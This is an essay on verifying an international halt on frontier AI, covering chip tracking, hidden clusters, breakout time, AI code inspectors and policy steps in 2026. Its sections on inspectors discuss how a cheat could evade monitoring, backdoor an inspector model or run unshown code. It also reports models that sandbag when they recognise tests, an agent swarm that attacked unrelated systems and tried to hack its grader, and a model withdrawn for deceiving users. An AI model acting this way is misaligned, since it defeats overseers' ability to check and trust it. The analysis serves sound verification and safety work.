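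Governments could impose the change because few companies make the necessary equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds about 60 a year. Each costs $200 million to $400 million and takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. ASML buys its mirrors from only one company, Zeiss of Germany. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and just three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. Uranium centrifuges are easier to obtain, since most of their parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier.

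China is the country most likely to build its own supply chain. According to Fithian, it has come closest, but it can make only the second-best kind of lithography machine and still buys other components abroad. The plan could therefore slow China down without its consent, but Holliday and Fithian don't claim that this would produce a ten-year pause. They assume that the US and China both want to stop if each can verify that the other has.

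### The chips that already exist

Ending production would not affect the millions of training-capable chips already in use. Under the plan, owners would gradually replace them with inference-only chips, and until then governments would have to register and monitor them much as in MIRI's draft. The hardwired pause would therefore start with the same inspections as a cap but rely on them less as the old chips are replaced.

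*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests some stopgaps for this period. Inspectors could wipe a data centre's memory every few minutes, so that a cheat would lose each new version of a model before they could finish copying it to other machines. Inspectors could also recompute the outputs leaving the building, which would make it very hard to smuggle out training data disguised as ordinary answers. The essay's guess is that either measure would defeat current training methods, and that finding ways around it would take at least a year unless AI sped up the research. Since the measures might take about a year to put in place, governments could have two years in total to develop something better.

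This applies only to chips that inspectors know about, and Fithian thinks governments would need to register "the vast majority" of AI chips. He is optimistic about finding them because they leave long paper trails. For example, a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment reports the purchase to the tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large deduction.

Registering the vast majority of chips may not be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If inspectors registered 95% of them, about a million would remain unregistered, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that monitoring new chips is not sufficient, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

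Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the other 4.5 million, and the number left unaccounted for would also be about a million. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers buildings that hold only about 15% of the total, though nobody has yet searched comprehensively with the powers of a government.

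### How small a hidden cluster can be

Data centres are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and an entire facility with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

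The table combines these findings with the time each cluster would need for a training run, based on the draft's assumptions about H100 efficiency. Following Kaplan, it uses 10²⁶ operations as a rough figure for a 2026 frontier model.

| H100s in the cluster | How easy it is to find | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide, even deliberately | 3 hours | 12 days |
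| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it if nobody has disguised it | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary commercial building | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Fits into a shipping container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 2 years | 200 years |

Someone with a well-disguised cluster of 10,000 H100s could thus repeat a frontier training run in about four months, if they knew the methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They add that their figures rest on a single study of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be much better at detecting such clusters.

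Fithian and Holliday reply that cheating has to happen on an enormous scale to matter. By Fithian's account, training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. With 10,000 equally good chips, the same work would take more than three years. He also points out that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, so a large secret project there would use a noticeable part of the national supply.

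The reply is convincing for a model as expensive as Astra, but much less convincing for one that needs only 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand H100s running for four months would perform about 10²⁷ operations, and the chips that trained Astra are probably faster than H100s. Kaplan's figures suggest that some developers can reach the frontier with a tenth of that number of operations or fewer. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, so a cluster of 10,000 would be less than 1% of them.

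### Smugglers and countries that stay outside

Paper trails also work badly for stolen or smuggled chips. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to the PBS News article *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Huang said that Nvidia had complied with US export controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. But a seller can obey the law and still not know where its products end up. A sales record identifies only the first buyer, who may claim the tax deduction and then sell the machines to somebody who keeps no records.

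A joint treaty would reduce future smuggling. The US enforces export controls against foreign buyers whose own governments have little reason to help, whereas under a treaty both superpowers would be looking for the same smugglers. A treaty would do less about chips that have already been smuggled. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise judges that newly made chips are considerably easier to track than chips that companies have already sold.

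Some countries may not join a halt. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which four countries have acquired the bomb in addition to the five original nuclear powers. It argues that American power did more than the treaty to stop the spread. Most US allies did without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, and the treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan.

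Scher and colleagues agree about the four countries but conclude that an AI treaty needs stricter controls than the nuclear treaty, because the world has lived with four extra nuclear powers but might not survive one superintelligence. AI inspectors would also have an advantage that nuclear inspectors never had, since a country that wants to make its own AI chips has to obtain ASML's lithography machines or replicate them. The nuclear record is a fair warning about countries that already own many chips when the treaty begins, but it is probably too pessimistic a comparison for countries that have none.

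### How better methods wear away a cap

A cap protects people only while a dangerous model needs more training compute than the cap allows. Suppose the cap is a hundredth of what a dangerous model needs today. If better methods divide that requirement by *r* every year, the cap works for ln 100 / ln *r* years.

| The requirement shrinks each year by a factor of | A hundredfold margin lasts | Margin needed for a ten-year pause |
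|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 1,000-fold |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 59,000-fold |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 60 million-fold |

Scher and colleagues used a factor of three, from a 2024 study of language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) later estimated gains of about sixfold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The invention of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A second jump of that size would shorten the 6.6 years in the first row to 3.8.

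The figures from late 2026 give no reason to expect slower progress while research continues freely. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR studied OpenAI's record of "pretraining loss", a measure of the errors its base models make in predicting text. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This suggests that a 2024 or 2025 estimate of how fast the compute needed shrinks may be too low. It doesn't mean that the compute needed now shrinks sevenfold each year, because loss also falls when developers use more compute.

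As better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, a cheat can use a smaller hidden cluster. If such a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, a cheat who wants to finish in four months needs 10,000 H100s. After a hundredfold improvement in methods, which takes 2.6 years at sixfold progress a year, 100 are enough, and the project fits into a shipping container. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model really requires. If the true figure today is 10²⁸ operations, the cheat needs a million chips at first, but getting down to 100 would take only another 2.6 years at the same rate.

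The draft partly addresses this by letting the head of the technical body lower the caps immediately for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous. The council can then make the change permanent. But a lower legal limit doesn't help inspectors find a container of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training requires fewer chips, while inspectors could still track new chips and monitor declared ones.

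The better remedy is to slow the progress itself, which is why the research ban matters. Eichengreen and colleagues say their pause could last ten years or longer, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. With a hundredfold margin, it can last ten years only if the requirement shrinks by less than a factor of about 1.6 a year. That is far below all recent estimates, but those describe a period in which thousands of researchers tested ideas on ever more chips and shared some of the results. A pause would take away most of the chips and many of the researchers. Kaplan, who stresses algorithms, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So a fall from a factor of six a year to 1.6 is imaginable, though nobody has experience with a ban of this kind.

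### Deterring most cheats and stopping all of them

Governments often judge verification by whether a country should expect to lose by cheating. Suppose a country gains *g* if it cheats undetected and loses *p* if caught. With a chance of detection *d*, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − *d*)*g* − *dp*, which is negative when *d* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *p*). If the penalty is three times the gain, any chance of detection above 25% makes the expected gain negative.

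*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. In one example, a country gains 0.7 by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time and restarts the race. A rational government would therefore comply if the chance of timely detection were above about 32% (0.7 divided by 2.2). Just above that threshold, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

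This isn't enough, because some potential cheats will calculate differently. A leader may overestimate the chance of hiding a project or see no danger in superintelligence. If someone expects to rule the world and values that at 20 times the penalty, the chance of detection has to exceed 95% to deter them.

The treaty also has to stop every possible violator, every year. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 1% chance per year of succeeding undetected. The chance that none succeeds in ten years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 90% requires cutting each violator's yearly chance to about 0.1%. The number of possible violators also grows as better methods make a dangerous project feasible for smaller countries and companies.

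More monitoring would help, but the countries would have to agree to it. In Gan's example, the chance of detection is 32% because monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a secret project, while the follower needs only 12 months to catch up. Letting just 10% of attempts succeed would require monitoring six times as intense, which is about three and a half times the most that either country would accept, given what it gains from the agreement. The payoffs are invented, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, countries could rationally agree to an amount of inspection that deters cheating but falls far short of preventing it.

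Eichengreen and his co-authors emphasise deterrence. They argue that the US and China are in a repeated game, in which a country that cheats for a quick gain loses much more when the agreement collapses. The argument is reasonable for most violations, such as a training run slightly above the cap, but weaker for a project that ends in superintelligence, because the winner may never have to play another round, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

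### Time to cheat and time to catch the cheat

How much monitoring a treaty needs depends heavily on its breakout time, the time a cheat needs to reach the forbidden capability. If inspectors have to catch nine out of ten cheats within four months, they need a 44% chance of finding each one each month. If breakout takes two years, a 9% chance each month is enough. The other governments also need some of that time to respond.

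*AI breakout time* proposes designing the whole pause around this number. The Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, and the essay recommends two to three years for AI. The target is longer so that governments would still have about a year to react if the real breakout time were only a third of the estimate. The limits on chips and models would also tighten if somebody leaked a better training method.

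A halt at today's frontier might therefore be too late. The essay estimates that AI could be one to two years from improving itself without human help, so it proposes that the companies destroy the weights of GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's strongest models. MIRI's draft and the hardwired pause both let people keep using existing models. Destroying weights would be cheap compared with destroying chips, but it would take valuable products away from a very large number of users. It could also set the frontier back only as far as the best models whose weights anyone can download, which the essay estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders.

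Breakout time can also shrink while everyone is complying. In Gan's model, the world's computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project would be in time at first but too late after a year. In the main example, the two countries can support an agreement for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, which is one reason to want AI to do some of the inspecting. Gan assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it, although in the same example a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of AI first.

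Under the hardwired pause, the stock of training-capable chips stops growing and then declines, so chip growth no longer shortens the breakout time. The 2025 draft lets the council limit chip production to prevent the same problem. Better methods would keep shortening the breakout time under both designs.

Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying the chips altogether. A cheat would then have to rebuild the industry, which might take a decade or more and would be very hard to hide. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they were optimistic that good verification, backed by governments willing to act on its findings, would be enough. They described their proposal as technically sufficient "if implemented today", and warned that further advances in AI could make it less effective. Since then, the models that a cheat could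 start from have become much better at AI research.

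## AI systems as treaty inspectors

As AI models become better at AI research, a treaty has to cover what people do with their chips as well as how many they own. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which proposes a way for rival states to check each other's data centres, argues that totals such as the compute used to train a model are not enough to rule out covert development. Inspectors would need to look at code, experiment logs and the requests people make to their models, all of which companies and armies badly want to keep secret.

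Nuclear inspectors had an easier job than inspectors of an AI treaty would. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. A missile is large, so an X-ray can rule one out without revealing much else. But a forbidden training method may be a few lines in a huge body of code, and a foreign expert who reads enough to find it will also learn how the rest works.

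An AI inspector could read code and report only whether it breaks the treaty's rules. AI could also search satellite images and trade records for hidden sites, and prove that monitoring software is free of a particular kind of flaw. These are all analytical tasks, unlike the mediation and persuasion a government might want from AI during negotiations.

### How an AI code inspector would work

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. One of the most promising for declared organisations, such as existing AI companies, is to have an AI screen all their production and research code. It might also read experiment logs and research documents. It would report, for example, that a piece of code contains a novel training algorithm, without revealing proprietary details to the human inspectors. A person would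 look at the code only if the finding warranted it.

Scher leaves open who supplies the model. In past treaties between two parties, the states sent their own human inspectors 95% of the time, while 47.4% of treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution (Uppsala University, 2026). If a treaty between the US and China followed the two-party precedent, each country would bring its own model. A neutral body could supply one instead, but it would probably have to start from an American or Chinese model, since those are the strongest.

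Both sides then have to check the model. They can agree on a file and record its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests that inspectors use hashes to confirm that approved software hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the original model was trustworthy. Nobody can rule out a hidden trigger, such as a comment that makes the model ignore any file containing it, by reading the model's billions of numbers. The two sides can only test the model on sample violations and see what it misses.

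The model also has to run somewhere both sides can trust. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that let one country run agreed code on its own secret data and give the other a result it can verify. Scher and Thiergart discuss sealed areas inside a processor that run only code both sides have approved, but doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a capable state. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes that guards and inspectors control access to the building and check the wiring. The equipment can in principle consist of off-the-shelf parts, and confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

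A company could still show the inspector one set of code and run another. Scher counts this among the main difficulties, because outsiders have to know that the right review happens every time. One remedy is a signed ledger of all the organisation's code, which inspectors can later compare with records of what the chips did. Those records could come from a second computer attached to each chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that this monitor could be easier to make than an AI chip because its work is less demanding, but it would also have to be secure.

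The last choice is how much the model may output. A yes-or-no verdict once a month carries at most 12 bits a year. A written explanation carries far more, and a tampered model could use one to leak secrets, since a 256-bit encryption key fits into 64 letters and digits. But an honest company that is wrongly accused can't rebut a verdict that comes without reasons. The explanation could go only to the company, which already knows its own secrets. A company that was cheating would then learn how it was detected.

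### What existing systems can do

Programmers already use AI to review code for bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks some of these tools could be adapted to look for treaty violations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives an idea of how well this might work. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code for 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input on which the repaired and unrepaired versions behaved differently.

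The model's code review found 11 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the rule itself, and 20 when the researchers supplied the rule. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being given the rule. Memorization may explain some of these results, because recent models could recall most of the bugs that had become public by 2024. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model could recall.

The large gap between 11 and 20 is a reason to write treaties with exact rules. "Use only training methods on this list" gives the inspector something definite to check, while "do no research that advances general capabilities" requires it to decide what counts. Even with exact rules, treaty inspection would be harder than this test, because a cheat would disguise a violation, while the bugs were accidents. The researchers could also confirm each bug by running the program, but no such test can settle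 whether an algorithm is novel.

AI companies already scan the use of their models for prohibited requests. Scher expects adding AI research to the list of prohibited uses would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the scanning covers every copy of every model.

AI is less helpful for finding hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images together with visits to suspicious buildings. AI could compare these images with data on power use, chip purchases and hiring for far more places than human analysts could. But small clusters look like ordinary commercial buildings from above, so better image analysis can't tell them apart. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips.

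Research can also require much less computing than training. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But some important methods show their value only in larger experiments, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

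### False alarms

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 declared sites, two of which violate it, and an AI inspector correctly classifies 95% of compliant sites and 95% of violating ones. On average, it will flag about 50 of the 998 compliant sites and 1.9 of the two violating sites, so only about 4% of its alarms will be correct.

If a second inspector is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, and both must agree before anyone acts, about 2.5 honest sites remain under suspicion and 42% of the alarms are right. But a cheat now escapes if either inspector misses it.

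| What triggers an alarm | Honest sites flagged | Cheats flagged, out of 2 | Alarms that are right | Chance that at least one cheat escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 50 | 1.9 | 4% | 10% |
| Two inspectors agree | 2.5 | 1.8 | 42% | 19% |
| Either of two inspectors | 97 | 2.0 | 2% | 0.5% |
| At least two of three inspectors | 7 | 2.0 | 22% | 1.4% |
| Two inspectors agree, but share half their mistakes | 25 | 1.85 | 7% | 14% |

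In the last row, whenever one inspector is wrong, the other has a 50% chance of being wrong too. This could easily happen if both came from the same company or learned from similar data. The second check then removes only half of the false alarms instead of 95%.

Anthropic reports that about 91% of Mythos's findings were genuine, but that rate may be too optimistic for treaty inspection because flaws are common in software. If cheating is rare among declared sites, an equally accurate inspector will produce mostly false alarms. The problem is worse in a search for hidden sites. With two secret clusters among 100,000 buildings, an inspector that is right 95% of the time would wrongly flag about 5,000 buildings.

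False alarms take up inspectors' time and could also expose secrets, because the obvious way to resolve one is to let a person read the code. Fifty honest sites would have to show a foreign expert exactly what the AI inspector was meant to keep private, and their governments might conclude that the alarms were an excuse for spying. A real cheat could also dismiss an accusation as another false alarm.

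### Proofs that monitoring software works

A cheat might find it easier to attack the monitoring equipment than to fool the inspector. In the same bug tests, Anthropic's researchers found a previously unknown flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks software before letting it run. The flaw could have let that part run unverified software. An inspector relying on that part to report what the chip was doing could have missed a treaty violation.

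A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned existing "fuzz tests", which try to crash a program with huge numbers of generated inputs, into mathematical statements. It then proved that 239 entry points into these libraries would not crash under stated conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the software and proved the new version. One bug appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary tests had little chance of finding it.

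Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Experts needed years to verify seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code.

Neither government has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a separate program can check each step, as Rocq did for Claude's proofs. Mathematicians now rely on such checkers too. The Riemann hypothesis proof has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but a small program can check it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of this checker in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. An American AI could write a proof and Chinese engineers could check it with their own program. An AI that had been tampered with, or that made too little effort, might fail to find a proof, but a sound checker would reject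 any false proof it wrote.

Anthropic's proofs apply only to the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. A program proven never to crash can still do the wrong thing, such as a monitor that reports "no violation" every time. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V chips, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a whole x86 Linux program, which AI models and human experts produced together.

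Problems can also lie in the software or hardware beneath a verified program. In *Who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. It still exposed a memory bug in the unverified software it ran on. A proof also can't stop somebody from rewiring the machine, so verified software still needs guards and cameras.

The hardest part may be stating what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language. The claim was that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51, when the answer is 45. The AI made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites an AI agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics passed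 the computer's checks 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original mathematics only 60.5% of the time.

For a treaty, experts from both sides would have to read the statement that the AI had proved. This is feasible because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. But no one knows how to write "this model recognises every forbidden training method" as a mathematical statement. Proofs can secure the equipment around an AI inspector, for example by showing that it can output only a verdict, but they can't show that the verdict is right.

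### When neither side trusts the inspector

Each government may suspect that the other has tampered with the model. Letting both examine it could ease that suspicion, but a government with its own copy can keep changing how it disguises a violation until the model fails to detect it. The 95% detection rate in the example is an average across violations, and a government that has done this might escape detection almost every time.

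OpenAI's November 2026 finding on covert underperformance, quoted by thezvi, suggests that an AI inspector could also do poor work without anyone tampering with it. Governments could hide known violations among real code and count how many the model catches. This would expose a model that is always careless, but it might miss one that works carefully only when it recognizes a test. Scher warns that models are increasingly aware of being tested, so the planted violations would have to look exactly like real ones.

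The usual reply is to use several independent models. If each government supplies one and keeps it secret until the inspection, neither can practice against its rival's model. The host can let an unfamiliar model read its code if the model runs inside the building and can output only a verdict. But requiring both models to agree no longer works, because a government's own model might never flag its violations. An alarm from either model would have to trigger a closer look, which brings back the 97 false alarms.

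A different kind of evidence would be a better second check. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared computation, compare a site's power use with its records, or interview staff. A hidden trigger in a model would not change an electricity meter's reading, and these checks are also less likely to share the model's mistakes.

Narrow tasks also help. An inspector that only compares code with a list of approved methods has less room for bad judgement than one that has to decide whether a project is dangerous. It's also easier to plant realistic test cases for a narrow task. But a clever violation may fall outside what the inspector checks.

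People should make the final decision before anyone imposes sanctions or shuts down a site. Scher notes that the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, so stationing permanent human staff at 1,000 sites is not absurd. Those staff could handle 97 alarms, but they would struggle if the AI flagged individual pieces of code instead of whole sites. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 possible flaws Mythos had found by May 2026.

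### Declared sites and hidden ones

Treaty inspection needs at most modestly superhuman AI, and the systems of 2026 can already do much of an inspector's work. An AI inspector doesn't have to persuade officials or overpower anyone, and it can work in a sealed building with very limited output. This makes inspection much safer than the uses of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he argued that no weak pivotal act exists.

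An AI inspector isn't entirely safe, since a model that can judge frontier research can probably help to do it, and a stolen copy would be valuable to anyone violating the treaty. A halt on AI development would also keep the inspector at the level it had when the treaty began, while a secret project might get better at disguising its work. Developers couldn't train a stronger inspector without training a stronger model, which the halt is meant to prevent.

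The system's code review could begin quickly because the tools exist and need only adapting, but its tamper-proof chips are still years away. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the US speed up work on verification between rivals now, before it knows whether it will need an agreement.

AI inspectors would meaningfully reduce leaks, mostly at declared sites. They would make it harder to hide banned research inside a legal company, or to use a large legal data centre to train a model with secretly developed methods. Governments might also accept inspections by AI that they would refuse from human inspectors. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI inspectors would have no code to read there.

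If ten possible violators each have a 1% chance a year of succeeding undetected, as in the earlier example, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds in ten years. If half of the 1% risk comes from declared sites and AI inspectors remove all of that half, the chance rises to 61%. To reach 90%, governments would also have to eliminate about four-fifths of the risk from hidden sites, mainly through chip tracking, spies and whistleblowers.

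## Autumn 2026: voluntary commitments, US–China talks and the problem of speed

Inspectors can't start work until governments agree to let them in. In 2026, AI companies and the US and Chinese governments took a series of public steps on the risks of advanced AI, which give some idea of how fast a pivotal process can move. The steps followed one another quickly, but by early December neither government had agreed to slow AI down.

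### A demonstration that moved officials

Critch and Christiano both hoped that AI companies could change officials' minds by showing them what AI can do. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of software flaws, had some of this effect. In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos had proved that AI was a matter of national strategic importance. Until then, few policymakers had seen a reason to do more than make companies disclose their safety procedures, so Anthropic had mostly supported laws of that kind, such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

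Amodei now wanted the US to regulate AI roughly as it regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. The Trump administration had by then issued an executive order on AI, which Amodei welcomed as an incremental step towards a larger government role. He still worried that such early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

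In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

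Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He thought an extra year or two with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

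Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He doubted that the industry should police itself.

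### The summit and the Accord

Two weeks later President Trump and President Xi met in Washington for three days. They agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also adopted Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

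The two governments scheduled the dialogue for November, when the presidents also planned to meet at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Neither plan included negotiations over a halt. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year to a year and a half and said he saw no reason to open up American AI to a country that was behind. China did not offer to slow down either. In its statement on the summit, it promised only a way to communicate about incidents and to discuss risks and benefits.

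On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists its four layers of oversight: controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks the controls, outside auditors who check them again, and an independent board committee that oversees the process.

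These are sensible precautions, but the signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares this language with the agreements that the US committee on foreign investment makes with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The committee's lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Its one firm promise is that the companies "will" meet regularly to establish standards.

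OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model deceived users and exceeded its instructions more often than its predecessor, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Altman described the cancellation as ordinary business, because users would not have liked the model, so it is weak evidence that companies will hold back a dangerous model that would sell well.

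### Two statements on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

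Anthropic separately moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company had already told investors about the delay in October. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Some of that rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, but investors clearly did not think a six-week delay would cost the company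 much.

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick. OpenAI would publish its own figures, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

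| Date in 2026 | Step | Firm commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Any limit on the rate of progress |
| 26 September | Trump–Xi summit | A channel for incidents and a dialogue | Which incidents count, and what the dialogue should achieve |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Six companies meet to set standards | Whether they adopt the four layers of oversight |
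| 30 November | Anthropic's statement | A six-week delay to one training run and a trial of a 14-day wait | When safety is good enough to continue |
| 30 November | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI publishes its perplexity figures | Where the limits are and who enforces them |

Even the first commitment has proved hard to keep in full. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. A rival government would presumably get even less access.

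Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a law would bind American companies, but it would still need a counterpart in China.

### How fast AI is moving

The best public evidence on the pace of AI in autumn 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a year, the company had made as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

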